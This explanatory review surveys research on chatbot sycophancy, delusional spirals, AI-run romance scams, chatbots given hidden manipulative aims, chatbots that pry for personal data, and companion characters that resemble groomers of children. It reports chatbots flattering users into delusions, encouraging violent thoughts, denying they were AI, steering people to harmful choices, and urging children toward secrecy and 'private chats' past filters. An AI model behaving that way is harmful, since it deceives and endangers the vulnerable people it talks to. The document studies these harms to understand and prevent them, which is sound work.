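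When researchers compare a sycophantic model with a neutral one, the effect on judgement mostly disappears. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either talked with an AI about personal matters every other day for three weeks or used no AI. Those with a sycophantic model felt more certain of their views than those with a challenging one, but not significantly more than those with a neutral one. They didn't rate themselves higher against the average person either. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one sycophantic conversation about a conflict blamed the other person no more than those who had a neutral one. Perhaps agreement has little effect on judgement and challenge has a considerable one, or perhaps the neutral model also came across as approving, as Cheng and colleagues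 suspected.

The strongest contrary evidence compares AI advice with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten of thirty decision tasks, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push these people apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought them together less, but still didn't push them apart. People also found that version slightly less useful and enjoyable, so demand for flattery may have a limit.

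Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the facts and counterarguments and allowed for the slant. That explanation may not apply to the widow. A chatbot has more information about investing than most users do, so they can learn something new even from a slanted answer, but its only information about her son is what she has typed. The experiment doesn't fully support this distinction, since moral and subjective tasks showed about as much convergence as the others. However, none of the tasks involved judging a real quarrel from one side's account.

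### How agreement adds up

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a sensible person could go wrong. Say the widow is 60% sure that her son is after the money, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × P(chatbot agrees, if she is right) / P(chatbot agrees, if she is wrong).

She assumes that "you're right" is three times as likely if she really is right, so each agreement triples her odds.

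| Agreements so far | Odds that she is right | How sure she is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 40.5 to 1 | 98% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but the fraction should be 1, not 3, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone would have agreed with her whether or not she was right. Its agreement gives her no evidence, so she should still be 60% sure however many times it agrees.

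Most chatbots agree too often, but not always. Suppose an honest adviser would agree with her 75% of the time if she were right and 25% if she were wrong, and that a chatbot behaves like this adviser in half its replies and agrees automatically in the other half. It then agrees 87.5% of the time if she is right and 62.5% if she is wrong, a ratio of only 1.4. Three independent agreements should make her about 80% sure, but three replies to the same story aren't independent, so she should be less sure than that. A disagreement from this chatbot is as strong evidence as one from the honest adviser, because the chatbot never disagrees automatically.

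A chatbot can also agree by choosing which evidence to show. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes sycophancy as supplying the examples one would expect if the user were right, instead of a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a classic puzzle in which people guess the hidden rule behind number sequences. Between the first and third rounds, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average. People shown random sequences that fitted the rule, by contrast, saw numbers they hadn't expected.

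### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, someone becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief through long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. In one, an accountant called Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and broke off contact with his family.

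Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a spiral requires any faulty reasoning by the user. They simulated a user who starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing yes or no with probabilities that match her current belief.
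2. The bot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial bot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the bot is impartial.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level. They called a spiral catastrophic if the user became 99% sure of the false answer. Each report for the false answer multiplies her odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one.

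An impartial bot almost never caused these spirals. A bot that was always sycophantic caused them in half the conversations, because she tended to end up believing whichever opinion she happened to voice first. Even 10% sycophantic replies raised the rate significantly. When she leans slightly towards an opinion, she is more likely to state it, and the bot then gives her another report in its favour, which makes her lean further. This happens even though the bot has no aim of convincing her of anything. A bot that invented facts at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented them to please her.

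Chandra and colleagues then forbade the bot to report anything false. Spirals became rarer but didn't stop, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention. Restricting chatbots to accurate statements would therefore help but wouldn't be enough.

The users in this model reason perfectly, but from a false assumption about the bot. They have no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult, and the question has only two possible answers. The model shows that sycophancy can produce a spiral even when the user reasons well, but it can't show how often this happens to real people, who can usually check what they hear.

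### Does a warning help?

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, catastrophic spirals were much rarer among users who were warned that the bot might be sycophantic and could estimate how sycophantic it was from its replies. Under Bayesian updating, a user who starts at 50% confidence and has the right model of the bot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. That could still be many people among a billion users. Moderately sycophantic bots did the most harm to the warned users, who soon recognized extreme sycophancy. The warned users also had more trouble with a bot that selected true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

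Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect.

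People who read the warning still felt just as understood, validated and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the influence may work through those feelings. In Bayesian terms, the readers judged the source less reliable but didn't give its claims less weight. Torres, too, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

### What the chat logs can show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from real cases. It analyses 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional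 thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs show that chatbots joined in the delusions and sometimes built on them, which couldn't be established from memories and news stories alone. But we can't tell from the logs whether agreement caused the delusions. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, and there is no matching set of logs from heavy users who stayed well. If 80% of the messages those users received were also sycophantic, the figure wouldn't explain why some people become delusional and others don't. An illness that was already developing could also make someone write for longer and press the chatbot harder for agreement.

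The order of events is hard to interpret for the same reason. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest, but a user who is already absorbed is likely both to declare love and to keep typing. One user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another, so the user and the chatbot clearly built that delusion together. The logs make it plausible that the loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation occurs in real life, and the controlled experiments show that agreement can shift a person's judgement. But nobody has observed the whole path from agreement to delusion under controlled conditions.

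The 19 cases also don't show how common spirals are. Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million Claude chats and estimated that roughly 1 in 1,300 involved distortion of the user's view of reality, according to Particle News' *New studies find sycophantic chatbots boost user certainty as disempowerment cases rise*. That estimate includes cases far milder than Torres's and covers only one company's product.

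### Friends take sides too

People who describe a quarrel may want support, and a chatbot that gives it may be doing what a friend would do. This objection is partly right, because the human answers in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came largely from strangers on Reddit, who can be blunter than friends. Responding to Shaoshuai Meng's letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues accept that the right comparison depends on whether people are using the AI as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and that any single human baseline is imperfect.

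But a friend's support usually carries some information. The widow's friend may have met the son, and has probably told her before that she was being unfair to someone. Friends who do agree about everything can harm each other. Chandra and colleagues point to "co-rumination", in which two adolescents keep validating each other's gloomy thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

People also seem to want different things from friends and from AI, at least when asked in advance. In Ibrahim and colleagues' work on sycophancy and relationships, participants valued emotional support and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued information equally from both. But after trying three kinds of chatbot, 55% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, while those who chose the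 challenging chatbot more often praised its objective advice.

A distressed person may well need validation before they can think about anyone else's point of view. It matters whether the chatbot accepts the widow's feeling ("Of course you're hurt") or endorses a claim about her son ("He's after your money"). Cheng and colleagues told both of their live models to be empathic and acknowledge feelings, so sympathy can't explain why people's judgements differed. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that comforted people first and questioned their account later, as a good friend often does.

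Over three weeks, people who used the sycophantic model also became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. In another experiment, after one sycophantic conversation about a problem, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

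## Does rapport help an AI to defraud people or extract their secrets?

Winning someone's trust to get their money is a form of social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money, access or information. One kind, romance-baiting, consists almost entirely of conversation. The scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. A widow who has come to believe that her son wants her house probably won't ask him about an investment that a new online friend has recommended.

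Rapport seems to add little to political persuasion, so it might add little to investment scams too, and victims might be deceived by the lie about the investment alone. But the gangs that run these scams evidently think rapport matters, because they spend most of their labour on winning trust.

### Hook, line and sinker

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and five victims about how the scams work. Of the insiders, 115 had done the low-level work, most because traffickers forced them to. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

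The researchers call the stages Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers message huge numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask anyone who answers about their job, family, hobbies and investing experience, and drop people who have little money or keep raising doubts. In the Line, a worker writes to the target every day, mirrors the target's interests and values, and confides an invented past. The worker gradually brings up investing, presenting it as something they happen to be good at.

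In the Sinker, senior staff take over and bring the target to a fraudulent trading site. The site shows false profits and often lets the target withdraw a little real money. The scammers then press for larger sums and invent fees or technical faults when the target tries to take money out. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and the Line, and the other 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology. These figures come from a single division, but insiders from other compounds described the same split between junior and senior work. Building trust takes so much labour because workers have to do it separately with each target, over weeks, and many targets never pay. The theft is short and involves only the people who have come to trust the scammer.

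The workers' attentiveness is mostly scripted. One trafficked worker recalled copying and pasting prepared dialogue, and also being trained to give the target "emotional value". *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man who posed as a Singaporean woman and had four days to win each victim's love. He typically chatted with more than 100 people at once and targeted about 50,000 in a month, so he can't have remembered much about most of them.

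### Replacing the workers

A language model can keep up scripted, attentive conversation with far more people than Koorimannil could. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies based on the victim's earlier messages. Nobody described an AI running the whole Line stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than a commercial model.

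The cost of human labour is probably no longer an obstacle. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a simulated online environment and found that medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams independently, and the safety features of the leading commercial models held up. But a simulation is much better at measuring what a scam costs to run than whether real people would fall for it.

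Companies have also found real scams that rely on AI. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, Anthropic reported a scheme in which more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Cambodian operation that committed romance and investment fraud. These cases don't show whether victims trust an AI more than they would trust a person reading from a script.

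### A week of texting

To test this, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was a language model. The other was a person whom the researchers had recruited from a university and trained for six hours. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' playbooks, though all the conversations stayed platonic.

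Participants then answered standard questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would appear in fewer than one study in a hundred if there were no real difference). They also reported more emotional trust in the model (p = 0.004) and a stronger sense of connection with it (p = 0.020). They rated the model as more reliable too, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The model's advantage was therefore clearest in the feelings closest to rapport.

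Participants sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages, more than twice as many as they sent the human. One man called the model "a very good listener" who made him feel heard and understood, and another participant found its company "almost addictive". A third briefly suspected they were talking to an AI because the answers were so caring, but believed the denial when they asked.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know the answer. Some participants may also have half suspected it all along and kept enjoying the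 conversation.

### Ten people against four

The difference in compliance is large but rests on very few people. The main text gives no p-value for it, and whether it passes the usual 5% threshold depends on how many people complied with both the model and the human. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six people complied only with the model and nobody complied only with the human. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both apps, then ten people complied only with the model and four only with the human, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

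The partners also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext: the humans a puzzle app and the model a productivity app. Someone might want help organising their week but have no interest in puzzles, whichever partner they trusted. The researchers could have avoided this by having each partner recommend each app to half the participants. The flaw affects only the compliance result, not the trust scores.

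It is harder to say whether the choice of human partners favoured the AI or the humans. Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would have done better, because they have months of practice and face violence if they fail. But a worker in Koorimannil's position divides his attention between more than 100 people, and may be a worse listener than a university employee with time set aside for the task. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study also dropped out, some for lack of interest. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked this kind of chat, which may have favoured whichever partner was better company.

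Even a perfect version of this experiment couldn't isolate the effect of rapport, because it would compare a model with a person, and the two differ in many other ways. The model may have answered faster or been better informed, for example. Gressel and colleagues also report trust and compliance separately, so we can't tell whether the participants who trusted the model most were the ones who installed its app. The trust result is fairly good evidence that a model can gain people's trust in a week, but the compliance result needs testing in a larger experiment.

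### Friendly messages and safety filters

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether the filters that companies offer to developers would detect such a scam. They had a model write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of the Hook and Line stages. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers then ran every message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective.

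| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Online-shopping scams flagged | Romance-baiting dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Perspective | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

None of the filters detected romance-baiting, because every flag in the last column was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's tool classed a teasing remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. A dialogue counted as flagged if even one message was flagged, and each ran to between 210 and 350 turns, so there were many chances for a mistake.

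OpenAI's and Google's tools unsurprisingly missed every kind of scam, since they look mainly for abusive speech. Llama Guard's result is more informative. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, but a week of kind messages contained nothing for it to flag. The dialogues also stopped before anyone asked for money. A filter that blocked such kind messages would have to block the bereavement counsellor's too, unless it could consider how the whole conversation developed, as some proposed detection methods do.

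The models themselves provided no better protection. When the researchers had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play a human character and asked outright whether they were AI, the models denied it in all 300 attempts. Francis and colleagues' more favourable result for leading models came more than a year later. Companies may have improved their safeguards in the meantime, or models may be more likely to refuse when the fraud is more obvious.

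### Advice with a hidden aim

A romance scammer has to build a relationship first, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice already assumes it is trying to help. A company or criminal could exploit that assumption without spending weeks building rapport.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, with 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o. Participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or quarrelling with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, or blaming oneself for everything. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the AI for at least ten turns.

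The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a hidden aim to move people towards one of the harmful options. A third version had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. The researchers counted how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Type of decision | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
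| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points, and adding the tactics did not raise them further. (The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral version, which would make the effect on financial decisions about 26 points.) With the tactics added, participants' ratings of the individual options shifted more in financial decisions but less in emotional ones.

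The third version could choose its tactics, and it tended to choose pleasant ones. In emotional decisions, 46% of its replies tried to make the user feel good, while only 5% used guilt. If pleasantness increased the AI's influence, we would expect this version to have done better than the one without a list. Instead, in financial decisions, 29% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the plain manipulative version and none for the neutral one. Urgency and diversion were also more common in financial decisions, so charm may not have been what made users suspicious.

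However, even the plain version had instructions to consider the user's feelings and weaknesses, and all three versions had a description of the user's personality. A capable model can probably use the common tactics without being given them. The experiment shows that a manipulator doesn't need to supply these tactics, but it doesn't show that they don't work. The choices were also hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so people had little information besides the AI's advice.

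In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 participants picked questions on subjects such as money, careers and relationships to discuss with GPT-4o. They rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging overspending or emotional dependence, and others had a benign one, such as encouraging people to seek support offline.

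Models with harmful aims moved people's beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction, while models with benign aims did not reliably move them. Shen and colleagues point out that many people already agree that they should rest or protect their privacy, which leaves a benign model little room to move them, so the difference doesn't show that models are better at doing harm. People's responses also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points among those who talked to a model with a harmful aim.

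Giving the model a profile of the user's values, personality and circumstances made no significant difference. When the aim was harmful, the model moved users' beliefs 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it. Advance information about the user also added very little in the political experiments.

Neither experiment allowed much time for rapport to grow, and people still followed bad advice. An ordinary helpful manner seems to be enough when the user is looking for help. Everyone in these experiments knew the adviser was an AI, so telling people this doesn't remove the danger. The University of Bayreuth (2026) describes similar work on investments, in which biased AI advice could steer people away from the best option even when they would have chosen it on their own. Fabian Herweg, one of the economists who ran the study, argues that the aims built into the system are what matter.

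### Asking for private details

In the Hook stage, before scammers ask for money, they ask about work, family and savings to learn who the target is and whether they are worth pursuing. False answers therefore waste the scammers' time.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, compared ways for a chatbot to get personal information from users. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open models with one of four approaches. The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct ones asked for it at every turn. A third kind helped with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal ones also helped, and they responded with empathy, accepted the user's feelings, promised confidentiality and told short stories about other people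 in similar situations.

All three prying approaches collected more personal information than the ordinary chatbot. More than 90% of people faced with these approaches gave some, compared with 24% of people who saw a form asking for it instead. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, though some people mentioned their health or income.

The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly less information than both the direct chatbot and the one that helped before asking, even though all three asked about equally often. This suggests that rapport is not the best way to extract information and that blunt questions work on many people, at least in a short paid study.

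Users were more honest with the reciprocal chatbot than with the direct one or the one that helped before asking. Its users were about as unlikely to report giving false details as users of the ordinary chatbot, and trusted it as much. Zhan and colleagues compared some answers with participants' records at the recruitment company and confirmed 40 cases of false information: 17 with the chatbot that helped before asking, 16 with the direct one, four with the reciprocal one and three with the ordinary one. The people who gave false information were protecting themselves, since the recruitment company already had the same details and the researchers could see them.

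People also expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the chatbot that asked direct questions, and one person said it felt like an interrogation. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot. A few objected to its stories about other people, which seemed inauthentic coming from a program, but none complained about its supportive tone.

Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the clear winner, which depends on what the person collecting the data wants. The number of true details is

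details collected × share that are true.

Suppose the direct chatbot gets ten details, of which 60% are true, and the reciprocal one gets seven, of which 90% are true. They then get nearly the same number of true details, 6 and 6.3 respectively. These numbers are invented because the experiment measured how many people lied, not what share of the details were false. A scammer who wants to keep talking to the same person for two months has a further reason to prefer the reciprocal approach, since its users don't feel that anyone is prying.

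The reciprocal chatbot's questions also followed more naturally from what people had said. One person described a difficult job to the chatbot that helped before asking questions. They expected it to ask about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. Some of the apparent benefit of empathy may therefore come from asking relevant questions. The two are hard to separate in practice because a relevant question is one of the main signs that someone has listened.

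### Trust in the speaker

Rapport could matter more in fraud than in politics. The widow can check what a chatbot says about an inheritance tax, but when a friend tells her that a trading site is safe, she has to rely mostly on her trust in him. We can call this the trust-against-reasons hypothesis. It predicts that rapport has more influence when a request depends on trust in the speaker than when the speaker offers reasons that the listener can judge independently.

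A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the probability, in the widow's estimate, that her friend is honest. If he is, she will gain G, and if he isn't, she will lose L. On average she expects to come out ahead only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

Suppose he promises a profit of £2,500 on £10,000. She should invest only if she is more than 80% sure that he is honest (10,000/12,500). If two months of affectionate messages raise her estimate from 60% to 85%, they change her decision without giving her any information about the investment. She can be much less sure about a free puzzle app because she has little to lose, so even a stranger might persuade her to install it. This is another reason why compliance with a harmless request doesn't reliably predict compliance with a costly one.

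Kaspersky, which sells security software, surveyed 2,806 scam victims, according to IDM's *AI Supercharges Messaging Scams, Global Study Warns*. More than half of successful messaging scams finished within 30 minutes of first contact, and the average loss was $733. Most scammers therefore don't need much rapport, but those who spend months building it often take far more. This may be because larger requests require more trust. But romance scammers also choose people with savings, which could explain some of the difference.

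Other evidence counts against at least a simple version of the hypothesis. Sabour and colleagues' participants followed harmful advice after a single conversation, and the pessimistic charity fundraisers in Genç and colleagues' experiment won slightly larger pledges although people trusted them less. Romance scammers also show their victims false profits and let them withdraw real money, which they would have little reason to do if affection and trust were enough. Political persuasion also depends partly on trust, since most people don't check a chatbot's figures and must to some extent take its word for them.

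The hypothesis is therefore plausible but untested, because no experiment here has varied rapport and the kind of request separately. An experiment could do this by having the same model talk to people for a week, warmly with half of them and politely but plainly with the rest, for equal lengths of time. At the end, the model would ask some people in each group to reconsider a policy in light of several arguments, and the others to put part of their study bonus into a scheme with only the model's word that it pays. If the hypothesis is right, warmth will make a larger difference to the second request.

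Researchers could also let some participants read independent reviews of the scheme before deciding. If warmth works through trust in the speaker, it should matter less to people who have another source of information. Such an experiment would need far more than 22 participants. If warmth raised compliance from 20% to 30%, for example, they would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

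## Can a chatbot groom a child?

Grooming means building trust with a child, or another vulnerable person, to exploit them. Like a romance scam, it consists largely of friendly conversation, so a language model could help an offender much as it helps a scammer. Campaigners have also accused companion chatbots of grooming children in cases where a child was typing to a character on an app and no human offender was involved. Whether the word fits those cases affects whom we blame and what a law would have to forbid.

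### How people groom children online

In *Understanding Grooming Discourse in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam (2016) analysed 24 chat logs, totalling about 75,000 words, in which men wrote to volunteers posing as children. The volunteers worked with an American foundation that publishes such logs after a court convicts the man.

The researchers divide online grooming into access (making contact), approach (asking to meet in person) and entrapment, which covers the rest of the conversation. During entrapment, the groomer builds trust through small talk, compliments, personal details, and talk about activities and relationships. He isolates the child, for instance by telling her he has never met anyone like her. He also tests her compliance, and may do this by seeming to leave a decision to her ("just an idea, up to you"), sounding more cautious than she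 is, or hinting that she lacks the nerve. Finally, he introduces sexual talk, which prepares the child for abuse and may also be what he wants from the conversation.

Trust-building was more common than isolation, compliance testing, sexual talk or requests to meet. Men who did more trust-building also tended to do more isolating, talk more about sex and ask more often to meet. Chat length may partly explain this, since a longer chat can contain more of each behavior.

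In these logs, the parts of grooming overlapped instead of following one another in stages, as older accounts describe. The men tested compliance from the beginning, perhaps because online groomers often write to several children at once and want to learn quickly who will comply. Not all of them relied on rapport. The seven who used the most explicit sexual language did less to build trust, and they were younger, averaging 27 years old, compared with 41 for the seven who used the least.

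The logs include only men who were caught, and these men were writing to adults who were collecting evidence and may have continued conversations that a child would have left. The logs are therefore better evidence of what groomers write than of what works on children.

### With an offender and without one

The word "groom" clearly applies when a man uses a language model to groom a child, because he supplies the intention and the model is his tool. A model could write like a fourteen-year-old, and the safety filters that let through a week of romance-baiting would probably let through its early messages too. Character.AI, an app on which users create characters for others to talk to, hosted some with the names, pictures and voices of small children, and ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) raises the possibility that offenders used these for practice.

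The word "grooming" is harder to apply when a companion character flatters a child, calls their relationship special and suggests hiding it from her parents, but nobody behind the character wants to abuse her. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* quotes a widely used definition by Gillespie, in which grooming is what a "would-be abuser" does to gain a child's trust and get her to accept abuse. A chatbot isn't a would-be abuser in any ordinary sense. *Online Child Sexual Grooming Discourse* (Lorenzo-Dus, Evans and Mullineux-Morgan, 2023) treats online grooming as an illegal practice of manipulation, which also seems to require someone to carry it out. The word could mislead people into looking for a predator inside the software, when they should be looking at whoever chose its training, characters and age checks.

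One argument for calling it grooming is that a child can't see anybody's intentions. The same messages may teach her the same things whether an adult or a chatbot sends them, such as that an adult's romantic interest is flattering and that parents needn't know. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised ParentsTogether Action, argues that such conversations could give teenagers harmful ideas about intimacy and boundaries. A company can also foresee that if it trains a model to stay in character, lets anyone publish a character and admits thirteen-year-olds, some of those children will end up in romances with adult characters.

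Some definitions of grooming are wider than Gillespie's. *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming* (Elliott, 2019) covers any illicit or illegal goal that requires another person's compliance or submission. This would include the romance scammers, but it still requires someone to have the goal. A company that wants children to keep chatting does have a goal, though keeping customers isn't illicit in itself.

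The person who wrote the character is an intermediate case. A user who publishes an adult character that pursues schoolchildren may know what he is doing, even if he never talks to a child himself. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers published a character of their own, it became available immediately, apparently without any safety review.

It seems clearest to say that a chatbot can reproduce the pattern of grooming, but to reserve the word "groomer" for people. The company may still be to blame for what it knew and failed to prevent, as a manufacturer may be when its product injures children.

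### Fifty hours on children's accounts

The most direct evidence that a companion app can produce this pattern comes from a test of Character.AI by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. Adult researchers created accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they picked ten characters that were likely to appeal to someone with that child's interests and had at least 5,000 user interactions. They talked to every character for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They then held longer conversations with 26 of the 50, for about 50 hours in total.

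The researchers logged 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The grooming category was broad, covering simulated sexual acts but also flirting, excessive praise, offers of gifts, calling the relationship special, and non-sexual touching, such as picking someone up. All 296 replies came from characters presented as adults, but the total doesn't show how many were as serious as the worst examples in the report, or how often the character started the harm rather than being prompted by the researcher.

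Whether the chatbot or the child starts the deception matters a good deal here. In one conversation, a chatbot character written as a 34-year-old art teacher swore a 12-year-old to secrecy and then hinted at romantic feelings for her. This looks like a groomer's method because the character began it. In another, a 14-year-old asked a homework helper to pose as a school friend when it messaged him, so that his parents wouldn't worry, and it agreed. This helped him deceive his parents, but it is closer to sycophancy because the idea was his.

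The coding list includes praise, secrecy and moves to private places, but no equivalent of the compliance testing in Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues' logs. The researchers may not have looked for it. Compliance testing is also less useful to a chatbot than to an offender, because a chatbot can answer everyone and doesn't need to choose the child least likely to tell.

The choice of characters probably raised the count. Some were billed as boyfriends, and a romantic character tends to continue a romance. The researchers also dropped characters that gave perfunctory answers, keeping for the longer round only those that offered their own ideas, followed the child's topics and asked questions with apparent curiosity. Selecting for responsiveness makes sense if children also prefer lively characters, but it means the rate doesn't describe the average character on the app.

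The platform's filters blocked some sexually explicit messages. One character responded by urging the child to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether Action compares this to predators who move children from a supervised site to an unsupervised one. In another conversation, a character playing a therapist asked a 13-year-old her age, and the filter stopped her from typing it. The filters seem to have screened for particular words or scenes, and much of what resembled grooming contained neither.

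The test showed that in 2025 Character.AI's characters would write such things to accounts whose owners said they were children. It didn't include adult accounts or other apps for comparison, so we can't say whether the characters treated children differently from adults. It also couldn't measure harm, because no children took part.

### What Meta's staff approved

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that makes it harder to argue that such conversations are accidents no company wants. According to *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Dawn's publication of the report, the document ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child, and comments on a child's attractiveness, but not describing a child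 under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with company policy, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He admitted that Meta had not always enforced its ban on these conversations.

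The document is strong evidence that somebody considered in advance how a chatbot might flirt with a child and decided which replies to allow. It is much weaker evidence of what Meta's chatbots usually did, because the standards described acceptable replies rather than ideal ones, and Reuters' account gives no count of conversations. Still, a contractor who followed the rules would have approved a flirtatious reply to a child, and a model trained on such judgements would have been less likely to stop producing such replies.

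### Deaths, lawsuits and surveys

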